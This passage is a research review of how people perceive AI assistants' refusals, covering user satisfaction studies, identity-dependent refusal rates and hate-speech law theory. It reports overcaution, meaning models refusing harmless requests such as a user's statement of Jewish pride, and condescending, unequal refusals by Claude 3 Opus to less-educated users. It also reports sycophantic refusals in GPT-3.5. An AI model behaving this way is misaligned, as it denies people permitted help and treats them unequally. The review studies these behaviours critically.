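Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how users react, so they don't know whether anyone felt ashamed, trusted the assistant less or tried to argue with it. Their results show that assistants often use language that could insult people, but not how often people feel insulted.

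### Annoyance at not getting an answer

People can dislike a refusal without feeling insulted. Someone who doesn't get the summary they wanted may be annoyed as they would be by a jammed printer. They feel insulted only if they think the refusal expresses a low opinion of them. Most studies of users' reactions measure how much people like a reply, which makes it hard to distinguish annoyance from insult.

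Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. In each comparison, the user had sent only one message. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with about 88% accuracy.

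| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a disclaimer about ability | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal because of inability | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and refusals because of inability won 13%. The gap may show that people especially resent moral judgment, but it could also arise because the two kinds of refusal answer different requests. A refusal to give today's gold price may be competing with an invented price, whereas a refusal to explain how to hack a computer may be competing with actual instructions. Pasch's ethical category also includes replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which contain no explicit moral judgment.

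Answers with an ethical disclaimer did slightly better than ordinary answers, which suggests that users will accept some moralizing if they get what they asked for. This is also evidence against the idea that people mind moral language most. The comparison is rough, because only about 1% of replies were of this kind and they came in response to particular sorts of request.

Pasch also found that people were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and closely related to the request. The results are good evidence that refusals annoy people, but they don't show how much of the annoyance comes from feeling judged, because Chatbot Arena doesn't ask people why they preferred a reply.

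*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of refusing by having 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The most successful was a partial refusal, which gave general information but left out details that someone could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

The study also varied the user's motive for asking, and this made almost no difference. If people disliked refusals mainly because of the false accusation, those with innocent motives should have minded them more than those with bad ones. The result suggests that most of the displeasure came from what the reply withheld. But study participants may have little at stake, and might not take an accusation as personally as someone with a real problem.

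Even refusals without any moral content are unpopular. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 factual questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared replies, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the replies were refusals. These either said only that the AI was unable to answer or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

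Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason for refusing raised the average rating for refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the average was 1.24 without a reason and 1.41 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

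These refusals gave participants little reason to feel judged, so the low ratings mostly reflect the inconvenience of not getting an answer. Because people gave 1.2 out of 5 to an assistant that merely said it couldn't answer a question about finance, a low rating in a study of ethical refusals doesn't show that people were reacting to the moral content.

Refusing didn't make the assistant seem more careful, either. Participants rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People who particularly dislike uncertainty also gave systems that refused worse overall ratings.

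The explanations in Nahar and colleagues' study may have stopped helping because they became repetitive: participants who saw four refusals with reasons read only two different reasons, each twice. It isn't clear whether repeated ethical reasons would also stop helping. An assistant that keeps saying it lacks information starts to look incompetent, while one that keeps raising ethical concerns may seem to have formed a view of the user.

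### Being mistaken for a risk

Interviews can show whether people feel insulted by a refusal, because participants can explain what they took it to mean. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered refusals while seeking support.

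One man told an assistant that alcohol made him more tired now that he was older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had only been chatting. The reply made him feel that the assistant was no longer on his side, and he began to worry about what might happen to the information he had shared. He also found the reply "infantilizing", because he obviously knew he could see a doctor.

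Grice's theory predicts this kind of implicature. Advice to see a doctor is informative only to someone who hasn't thought of it, so by giving the advice the assistant implied that he hadn't.

Another user asked about ritual uses of a prayer, and the assistant said it couldn't break curses. At other times it offered to talk about fiction instead. The user called such replies insulting and blamed Western assumptions about religion. A third user, who has a disability, objected to refusals that recommended a walk outside, because not everyone can take one. She felt ashamed the first time an assistant told her it couldn't discuss something, and said many users experience such refusals as "shaming and blaming".

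Tang and colleagues observed that users often read a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong, rather than taking its words literally. The experiments with coloured shapes and ironic remarks, by contrast, suggested that people read less into an AI's words than into a person's. People can still be hurt by a refusal even if they believe that an AI has no intentions. One participant, whose assistant had refused to help during an online argument, knew it was only a machine with safety rules but still felt "kind of betrayed".

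A refusal can hurt someone without making them feel insulted. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, because he had come to see it as a friend. He was grieving for a relationship, and he could do that without believing ChatGPT thought badly of him. He later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than it would be for many people.

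The professionals generally supported sending people to human care, but they, too, worried about how refusals might sound. One said that a user who already felt hopeless would probably think, "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A bare refusal could lead to that conclusion even if it was polite and didn't criticize the user.

Some users wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing, which would let them correct a misunderstanding. The woman with a disability praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. That excuse would be dishonest if the company had forbidden the topic. She also preferred an open refusal to a reply that changed the subject in the same friendly voice, because she could at least tell what was happening.

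Interviews with six users, all volunteers, can't show how common such experiences are. The survey suggests opinion is more mixed. Participants rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and the averages were close to the middle, at 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals. The examples came mostly from complaints in news stories and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals might have scored better. But the interviews do show that some people feel insulted by refusals, and that polite wording isn't enough to prevent this when the assistant has misunderstood them.

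### Whether refusals depend on who asks

None of these users could tell whether the assistant would have answered somebody else. Researchers can find out by sending the same request with different descriptions of the person making it.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked language models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of an imaginary user before each question. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer 3.61% of the time without a biography, but almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

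The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in about 44% of those addressed to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also refused to answer some of these users' questions on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

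This is the clearest evidence of insult in any of the studies that vary the user's identity. Mocking someone's English is plainly insulting, so there is no need to survey users to establish that. But the biographies may have made the problem look worse than it was. Language models wrote most of them, and the researchers admit that the biographies tend towards caricature. Claude may have been imitating their style as well as responding to the people they described. The model also dates from early 2024, so its behavior is weak evidence of how Claude behaves now.

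Other studies found only unequal rates. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, each after an introduction from an imaginary user. They deliberately chose borderline requests, which the model had refused for some users and not others in a pilot, so their rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen. The model tended to refuse people political arguments they were likely to disagree with:

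| Request | Refusals for conservative users | Refusals for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning argument | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning argument | 68% | 40% |

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's habit of going along with a user's views. In this case, it kept arguments from the people who might have learned the most from them. A liberal preparing for a debate, for example, would have had more trouble getting the model to make the case against gun control than a conservative who already knew it.

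The model also seemed to guess people's politics from other facts about them. To measure this, Li, Chen and Saphra listed the model's refusal rates for each imaginary user across all the requests, and calculated how closely each list correlated with the average lists for conservatives and for liberals. A group's score was the average, over its members, of

correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals

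A positive score means that the model treated the group more like conservatives. Older users scored higher than younger ones, and white users higher than Black users. The model also tended to treat football fans as more conservative if their team's real supporters were more conservative, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans at a high rate for every kind of request.

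If GPT-3.5 refused to give a Black user a conservative argument because it inferred from his race that he was liberal, it made the same sort of mistake as the hotel guest who took a Black man for a valet. That could be an expressive harm even if the refusal was polite. But refusal rates can't establish that the model made this inference, and the user would have had no reason to suspect it.

Some of the other differences are less reliable. GPT-3.5 refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when they came from women, younger people and Asian Americans. But ChatGPT had written only five introductions for each group, and when the researchers generated a second set for the same racial group, the refusal rate for this kind of request changed significantly. Some of the apparent bias could have come from a few accidental details in the introductions. The refusal rate for political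 requests didn't change significantly between sets.

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal as Silence*, found large differences by gender identity in GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that could analyse images. An earlier version of the work, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), by Luo, Kim and colleagues, gives the details. The researchers asked the model to classify the faces in 630 images as female or male. They used one prompt without a persona and twenty that stated a race and gender identity. GPT-4V refused much more often when the prompt said that the user was transgender or non-binary than when it said they were a man or a woman:

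| Stated race | Transgender | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 30% |
| Asian | 46% | 39% |
| Black | 40% | 40% |
| Hispanic | 38% | 25% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 32% | 18% |

A transgender researcher who wanted help sorting photographs would have had good reason to complain about these rates, but the prompts make the cause hard to identify. They stated the user's identity, continued with "my response is" and offered a choice between female and male, so the model was in effect completing the user's own answer. Its refusals might reflect reluctance to attribute a binary judgment to a non-binary person rather than less willingness to help one.

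The pattern also held only partly in the next task. When the researchers asked GPT-4V which features had led to its classification, it refused about 32% of the time without a persona. With transgender personas it refused less often, on average 26% of the time for images of women and 23% for images of men. Most of these refusals used the same polite statement, whoever was asking, that the model couldn't provide personal details about people in images.

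Luo and colleagues describe refusal as a "communicative act". A refusal does communicate that the user won't get what they asked for, but in Anderson and Pildes's terms, the difference in refusal rates may express an attitude without communicating it. That difference harms the refused user even if no one notices it, because they have to do the work by hand or go without while someone else gets an answer.

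Models can also react to a stated identity but not to other signs of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, by asking them to complete 2,219 sentence openings about race, gender, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, he gave the instructions in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English without saying anything about himself.

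The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the instructions were in African American or Singaporean English. This suggests they were reacting to the word "Black" as a sign of a sensitive subject rather than to an impression of who was speaking. But the dialect versions were also much more casual, with phrases such as "Yo" and "a quick lil' one-sentence response", so informality might explain some of the difference.

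A man who mentions his race and then can't get an answer may reasonably feel that the assistant treated his identity as a problem. Being told that the assistant overreacted to a word might make him less angry with it, but not necessarily with the company. The dialect speakers got fewer refusals, but the replies they received were more negative, especially about politics and religion.

A user's apparent politics still affected refusals in some newer models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer political questions for 34.6% of profiles that suggested a conservative user and about 22% of those that suggested a liberal one. The gap between racial groups was larger, at 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest refusal rates. Llama 4 Scout also refused conservatives more often than liberals. Unlike GPT-3.5, these models disadvantaged conservatives whatever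 the topic, so an attempt to match the user's opinions can't explain the bias.

Although three of these studies appeared in 2026, none tested the leading assistants released that year. Li and colleagues did test several 2026 models, but their prompts didn't vary who was asking. So there is good recent evidence about how assistants word refusals, but much weaker evidence about whether they treat users equally. This may be partly because researchers who check chatbots for bias often discard refusals before scoring (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026, *Refusal Is Not Scored*).

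The gap matters more now that assistants can remember their users. Experimenters had to attach a biography to each request, which few people would do in ordinary use. But in 2024 Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned that ChatGPT's memory feature could carry personal details from one conversation to the next, as did Li, Chen and Saphra. The gay teenager might have mentioned his sexuality weeks before he asked about his classmate. If that old remark made the assistant more cautious, he would be unlikely to connect it with the refusal.

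## What refusals tell the groups named in a request

A person who asks an assistant for insults about Mexicans probably isn't Mexican, and few Mexicans will see the reply, but it can still matter to them. If an assistant readily mocks one nationality but refuses to mock another, people of both nationalities may wonder what the company behind it thinks of them. Researchers test for this unequal treatment by sending the same request about many groups, instead of varying the person who asks.

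### Hateful requests

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 hateful requests from an existing collection. One asks for a blog post suggesting that a group is unworthy of good education and healthcare. They replaced the group in each request with each of 41 groups in turn (21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations). They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran Gemini at two settings of its safety filter.

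| Trait | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |

The models complied most readily with requests about heterosexual people, but no other sexual orientation stood out in all of them.

The replies varied significantly between groups for every model and trait, except that GPT-4o's replies were about the same for all five genders. The paper gives two *p*-values for this result, 0.087 in the main text and 0.209 in an appendix, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The chi-square statistic, which grows as the groups' results diverge, was 10.9 for GPT-4o and 867.5 for Llama on the same prompts.

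Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that models generally refuse more often when the target is a marginalized group. That fits the results for transgender people, but not those for women or for Taoists, a tiny minority in most English-speaking countries. Perhaps the models respond most to prejudices that English speakers often discuss in public, such as antisemitism, and less to those they hardly ever discuss, such as hatred of Taoists.

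The researchers also tried combinations such as "Mexican men". Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate sharply. Adding "men" usually lowered the rate for nationalities and religions that had high refusal rates on their own.

Refusals also differed in length. Khorramrouz and Levy compared only prompts that a model had refused for every group within a trait, such as every gender, and found that refusals to insult men were longer on average than refusals to insult other genders. Lengths differed significantly between groups for every model and trait except sexual orientation in Llama. The difference might suggest that an insult to men needs explaining, while an insult to transgender women is too obviously wrong to discuss. A transgender woman could be glad of that, or she could feel that men get a reason while her group gets a stock phrase. The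 study didn't analyse what the longer refusals contained.

The study's automated counts of full refusals are fairly trustworthy because they closely matched the judgments of two human annotators. The automated method was much worse at distinguishing compliance from partial refusal. The researchers sent each prompt only once, and most of the original requests came from a machine rather than real users.

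Khorramrouz and Levy published the study at a conference in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024. Newer work suggests that gaps of this kind depend heavily on the model. In a study reported in November 2026, Kashif and colleagues asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain its answer for 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. When the researchers asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, never refused.

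*VISTA* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found the same split between models. Phi-3.5-Vision refused to answer questions about 64.7% of pictures of Asian people, 58.3% of pictures of white people and 49.1% of pictures of Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL also refused most often for Asian people. Four other models refused no more than 2.2% of the time for any group. Special care for marginalized groups is a hard way to explain why Phi refused more often for white people than for Middle Eastern people.

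These experiments show that a model can treat groups unequally, but none of them included the leading assistants of 2026.

### Reading an unequal refusal rate

If an assistant refuses to mock Jews more often than it refuses to mock the French, the most charitable explanation is that it is protecting people who face more danger. An article blaming Jews for the world's wars would repeat a conspiracy theory that has helped justify murder, whereas one blaming the French would mostly puzzle readers. An assistant could therefore care equally about both groups and still refuse to write only the article about Jews.

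But the assistant might also treat the group as unmentionable. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about the stigma of abortion while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused outright, sometimes saying that the answer options stigmatized people who had had abortions. It refused for 60.0% of characters aged 15 to 18 and 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, and some refusals cited the character's age. A questionnaire about stigma has to mention stigma, so an assistant that won't discuss it also prevents people from reporting it. A woman who saw such a refusal might conclude that her experience was too shameful to record.

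The assistant may also be treating the group as fragile. In *“Hate Speech” and the New Tyranny over the Mind*, the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, complains that bans on hate speech would turn the country into a confederation of groups "whose fragile identities must be honored and sheltered from criticism". That complaint is about the law, but a member of a minority could make a similar one about an assistant. If an assistant refuses to write gentle jokes about Ramadan for a Muslim comedian but readily writes them about Lent, she may feel that it has decided for her that Muslims can't laugh at themselves.

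Finally, the difference might show that the assistant cares little about the groups it agrees to mock. On this reading, the assistant was right to refuse to insult Jews, and the problem is the essay insulting the French.

All of these explanations predict more refusals of hateful requests about Jews, so sending more hateful requests can't separate them. Other evidence could:

| Explanation | What would support it |
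|---|---|
| The assistant protects the group | It answers harmless questions about the group as readily as questions about others |
| It treats the group as unmentionable | It also refuses harmless requests, even from the group's own members |
| It treats the group as fragile | It gives facts about the group but avoids mild jokes and fair criticism that it allows about others |
| It cares less about other groups | It degrades them even when the user makes clear that the text will hurt someone |

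More than one explanation may be true of the same assistant. A developer's internal records could also help by showing whether staff chose the difference or never noticed it. To learn how members of the groups interpret the refusals, researchers would have to ask them, which none of these studies did.

### When an assistant agrees to mock the majority

Two replies that Khorramrouz and Levy reproduce show why people in less protected groups might object. A user asked for a biased piece implying that separated men are irresponsible and unable to commit, and the model wrote it. Another user asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't have important jobs in technology. The model added a disclaimer, then argued that Canadians may struggle to assert themselves and make tough decisions.

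A man in a custody dispute wouldn't find the first piece harmless, and it would be little comfort to him that men as a group hold a great deal of power. He could also point out that the company gave no reason for treating him differently. If its published rules forbid hateful content based on sex or nationality, they presumably cover men and Canadians too.

The same words are usually thought to do more damage to a group with a long history of persecution. The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre (2022) partly agrees. He argues that hateful replies to oppressors can also do serious harm, because a speaker's power depends partly on the setting, and someone from a dominant group may have little power in a particular school or workplace. But he still sees a crucial moral asymmetry between such replies and the hate speech of oppressors.

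That asymmetry is a good reason for an assistant to be more careful with a borderline joke about Jews than with one about the French, but not for it to write an essay calling anyone unfit for a job because of their nationality. A company could remove much of the disparity by refusing seriously degrading requests about any group, without getting stricter about mild jokes.

Khorramrouz and Levy want models to judge a request by its content and intent, not by the group it names. This works well for plain insults, but less well for claims like "this group secretly controls the banks", because the group's name is part of what makes the claim dangerous.

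### Harmless requests that mention a group

An assistant has far less excuse for refusing a harmless request because of the group it mentions. In an example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that people might perceive as discriminatory or offensive, a refusal that protected no one and may itself have offended the user.

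Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with downloadable weights on four collections of harmful and harmless prompts. One collection, ToxiGen, contains about 125,000 harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of them overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The statements differed between groups, so their wording could explain some of the gap. Newer or larger models often did much better. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, refused only 2.0% of the harmless statements.

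These extra refusals don't seem to have provided extra protection. When the prompts were hateful, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful text for 0.19% of those about Jewish people, close to its highest rate for any group. That rate is tiny, and the two models that judged the replies often disagreed about which were harmful. But if the model refused harmless messages as a side effect of unusually strong protection, we would expect its rate of harmful text to be lower for Jewish people than for most groups.

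The study also claims, with only weak support from its results, that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful text for 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, by far the worst result for any model and group. In most of the other models, the rates for disability weren't unusual. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, had a rate of 0.05% for mental disability and 0.59% for Jewish people.

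False refusals can also hinder work against hate speech. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts to remove the abuse but keep the meaning. A moderator might use this to turn a slur-filled complaint into something people could discuss. The models failed to do this cleanly about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts.

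To see whether the subject mattered, the researchers calculated a ratio for each category:

bias ratio = category's share of the refused posts ÷ category's share of all the posts

Nationality had the highest average ratio of any category, at 1.63. At that ratio, if posts about nationality made up 10% of the collection, they would make up 16.3% of the refusals. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36. Race and sexual orientation were also above 1, but gender was at 0.81.

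These ratios probably overstate the effect of naming a group. The models tended to refuse the more abusive posts, and the calculation doesn't adjust for how abusive each category's posts were. The researchers also counted a rewrite as a refusal if it came with unnecessary moral advice. Swearing mattered less than one might expect, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in the collection with the highest refusal rates contained any.

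The pattern changed with the language. In Chinese, the models were most likely to refuse posts about politics, class and sexual orientation, and religion had a fairly low refusal ratio. In German, they were most likely to refuse posts about race and ethnicity. A company that had chosen to protect religious groups would presumably want to protect them in Chinese as well, so these differences were more likely unplanned.

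A refusal can harm members of the group it is meant to protect. A gay man who wants to quote a homophobic message in a complaint to his landlord, without repeating its worst words, may find that the assistant refuses to help. Dai and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media, where marginalized users reported that platforms removed their posts about hate speech but left the hate speech itself online. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, likewise expects authorities to enforce hate-speech laws in ways that further disempower marginalized people. An assistant can have this effect even when nobody is deliberately using its rules against them.

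However, a refusal that mentions a minority isn't always a reaction to that group. For *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), Ostrow and Lopez asked three older models how society views seven groups, including lesbians, bisexual people, nonbinary people and heterosexuals. They also asked for descriptions of characters and stories about them. In early trials, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused about a third of the prompts, so the researchers turned off its safety settings for the main experiments. The refusals that remained depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. Many included an apology that the model couldn't generalize about people from their gender or sexual orientation, a reason that also applies to heterosexuals.

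The answers did not always treat people better than a refusal would have. The models' stories about bisexual and nonbinary characters dwelt on hardship, and in one of them a bisexual character is accused of being "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". Someone who asked for a story about a person like themselves might reasonably have hoped for one that was less focused on hardship. An assistant can express a poor view of a group through what it writes about them as well as by refusing to write about them.

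The gay teenager's question about his classmate raised the more specific worry that assistants mistake information about gay people for sexual content. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Dai and colleagues cite earlier audits in which moderation systems wrongly flagged content about people's identities more often than other content. Those audits make the teenager's experience plausible, but they don't show that the systems thought the content was sexual.

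### The expressive case for hate-speech law

Refusals of hateful requests are easier to defend, and many people think they both keep ugly text out of circulation and show the people targeted that they count as equals. Legal theorists have debated a similar claim about laws against hate speech, which nearly all democracies except the United States have in some form.

One argument for hate speech laws is that they deter people from spreading hatred. *Hate speech laws* (Lepoutre, 2020), an article in *Legal Theory*, points out that reliable evidence for this is scarce. Countries define hate speech differently, victims often don't report it, and many other things affect how common it is. Some supporters therefore rely on what the laws express. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda describes a ban on racist speech as a statement that victims of racism are valued members of the community. The philosopher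 Jeremy Waldron argues that such laws assure people of their dignity, meaning their equal standing in society.

People in targeted groups seem to receive this message. Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara found little sign that Australia's laws had reduced hate speech, but the great majority of their interviewees from these groups valued the laws as a statement of support. According to *Why Hate Speech Laws*, a 2023 conference paper, courts and legislators in Canada, France and Belgium also care mainly about what such laws express.

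Lepoutre's objection begins with a question from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked why a solemn public statement isn't enough if the aim is to denounce something. Opponents of bans already recommend counterspeech, or answering hateful speech with speech that condemns it. So the expressive argument for bans succeeds only if a ban can convey something that counterspeech can't.

Like a ban, speeches and resolutions by presidents and parliaments can condemn racism with the authority of the state, and so can monuments to civil rights leaders. Supporters of a ban might say that punishment expresses stronger disapproval than any speech. Lepoutre replies that laws against discrimination and hate crimes also carry punishments, and imply that the prejudice behind those acts is wrong, without forbidding anyone to speak.

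That condemnation is indirect, as it is in a hate-speech law, which forbids people to express a view and only implies that the view is false. Lepoutre imagines a government that agrees with racists but bans racist speech to prevent unrest. Its ban would do nothing to affirm the victims' equality.

Waldron thinks bans on hate speech have an advantage because they work quietly. Lepoutre illustrates the idea with a schoolboy named Tom. If Tom's friends hang up a banner declaring that his nose is perfectly normal, people may start to wonder whether it is. Loud declarations that a minority is equal can likewise suggest that its equality is in doubt, whereas people in a society without hate speech can take their standing for granted. Lepoutre agrees about the danger of loud declarations. But a ban reassures people in this quiet way only if it gets rid of hate speech, so the expressive argument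 again depends on whether bans deter hate speech, a question it was supposed to avoid.

Matsuda also argues that a state becomes complicit when it tolerates hate speech and sends police to protect the speakers. Lepoutre answers that states protect many religions that contradict one another, and nobody thinks those states endorse them all. A state can also explain why it tolerates hateful speech and condemn its content, which cancels any suggestion of approval.

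He concludes that the expressive argument does not independently support bans, though other arguments might. Lepoutre (2017), in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, had already defended counterspeech as a better way to block the harm to dignity that worries Waldron. Bousquet (2022), by contrast, argues in *Words That Harm* that hate speech can erode its targets' dignity and that regulation can protect it.

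Lepoutre's case is persuasive when a government already condemns racism loudly and often, but it is weaker for real governments, which may say very little. If a country's leaders have never spoken up for a minority, its members can't take much comfort from knowing that those leaders could have. A ban might be the only official statement of support the minority gets there.

### The hateful essay

In the invented case of the hateful essay, the assistant refuses to argue that a religious minority is subhuman and rebukes the user for asking. The expressive argument for hate-speech law partly supports this response, because the assistant affirms that members of the minority are equals by condemning the request.

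Members of the minority named in a request don't hear the refusal, because the assistant rebukes one person in a private conversation, whereas a parliament passes a law in public. They can draw reassurance from the refusal only if they know the assistant generally refuses such requests, for instance because the company has published a rule or because people have tested it. A clear public rule probably matters more to them than a stern tone in each reply.

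Lepoutre's answer to the complicity argument doesn't apply to the assistant. An assistant that granted this request would write the essay itself, whereas a state that lets a bigot publish a pamphlet only permits someone else's writing. Adding a paragraph of disapproval at the end wouldn't cancel the assistant's contribution, any more than it would cancel a ghostwriter's. The refusal is therefore easier to justify than a ban, and it restricts users' speech much less because they can still write the essay themselves.

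His puzzle does bear on the rebuke, because it is unclear what scolding adds once the assistant has refused. A machine's rebuke has none of the authority of an elected parliament, and the company gives up almost nothing by issuing it. Assistants already give moral reasons for most refusals of harmful requests, so one more is unlikely to seem like a sign of special concern. The rebuke may also insult a teacher who wanted an example of propaganda for a lesson.

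Refusing without giving a reason also has a drawback. It is consistent with the view that the minority is too controversial to mention, even though "I can't help with that" spares the teacher and might seem to fit Waldron's preference for quiet reassurance. Citing company policy is hardly better. An assistant that cites its guidelines hasn't rejected the idea that these people are subhuman, and neither has the government that bans racist speech only to prevent unrest.

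The assistant could instead say, "I won't argue that any group of people is less than human." This rejects the claim without guessing why the user asked for it, and it doesn't single out the minority as needing special protection. It also commits the assistant to refusing the same essay about Taoists, Canadians or men.

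## How to measure what a refusal conveys

Most studies count refusals, label their wording or ask people how much they liked them. These methods don't show what readers conclude about the assistant. For example, members of a religious minority may find "I won't argue that any group of people is less than human" more reassuring than a rebuke, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

### Counts, labels and ratings

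Unequal refusal rates show that a system treats two groups differently, but not whether members of those groups see the difference as courteous or insulting. Counting refusals is also difficult. Dai and colleagues point out that open-source tools for detecting them perform significantly worse than proprietary models.

Labelling the text gives more detail, but it describes what models write, not how users interpret it. Some labels also depend on who applies them. In the study by Li and colleagues, human coders found 20 refusals that steered the user towards a morally better course of action. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized only 6 and labelled the other 14 as offering or providing other help. Users face the same ambiguity as the coders, since advice to talk to a neighbour instead of threatening her can seem helpful or patronizing.

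Readers' ratings on different measures tend to be correlated. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, satisfaction, helpfulness, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again rose and fell together, while frustration and disturbance moved the opposite way. This suggests people were mostly reporting whether they liked the reply, whatever their reason.

A better method would record what people believe about the assistant before and after they see a refusal. Psychologists have already used this method to study punishment.

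### What observers learn from punishment

When a school suspends a pupil for something other parents have never heard of, those parents may conclude that the pupil did something serious or that the head teacher is a bully. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) argues that observers judge the act and the authority together, by asking what would have led the authority to respond that way.

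In their model, observers imagine an authority choosing a response *p*, such as a harsh punishment, a mild one or none. The authority considers the effect on the person it punishes, *T*, which is negative for any punishment. It also considers how well the response fits the wrong, *J*, and what the response would cost or gain the authority itself, *S*. Leaving out two scaling constants, the total value of a response is

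*U*(*p*) = *bT*(*p*) + *jJ*(*p*) + *sS*(*p*)

The weights represent the authority's motives. The bias *b* is positive if the authority wants to spare the target and negative if it wants to hurt them. The authority's concern for justice is *j*, and its selfishness is *s*. *J* is highest when the harm to the target balances the wrongness of the act, *w*, and it falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh.

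The authority tends to choose the response with the highest total:

P(*p* | *w*, *b*, *j*, *s*) ∝ exp(*βU*(*p*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger *β* means that the authority chooses the best option more reliably. An observer who sees the response then reasons backwards:

P(*w*, *b*, *j*, *s* | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | *w*, *b*, *j*, *s*) × P(*w*, *b*, *j*, *s*)

Under Bayes' rule, an explanation starts with the credibility the observer already gave it and gains more if it made the response likely. If a punishment seems too harsh, either the act was worse than the observer thought or the authority is unjust. Observers mainly revise whichever belief they held less firmly.

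*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), an earlier conference paper with the same main title, tested a version without the selfishness term on 100 American adults. Each read five stories about imaginary societies in which an authority caught somebody doing something unfamiliar. Some stories described the authority as fair or unfair, and others described the act as harmless, annoying or seriously harmful. Participants rated the act and the authority on seven-point scales, then rated them again for each possible response by the authority.

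When participants knew only that the authority was fair, they judged punished acts about 1.7 points more wrong than unpunished ones. The difference was roughly half as large when the authority didn't care about justice. Punishing a seriously harmful act, rather than letting it go, made the authority seem about 2.4 points more concerned with justice, while punishing a harmless act made the authority seem about 1.2 points less concerned.

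The 2025 paper repeated these findings and extended them in three studies with 1,254 people. In a typical story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and decides whether to take all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In some versions, the two are allies or competitors, and in others Paji stands to gain or lose by punishing. People learned more about how wrong an act was when an ally of the target punished it, since allies usually protect each other. By the same logic, people should learn more about a request when a permissive assistant refuses it than when a strict one does.

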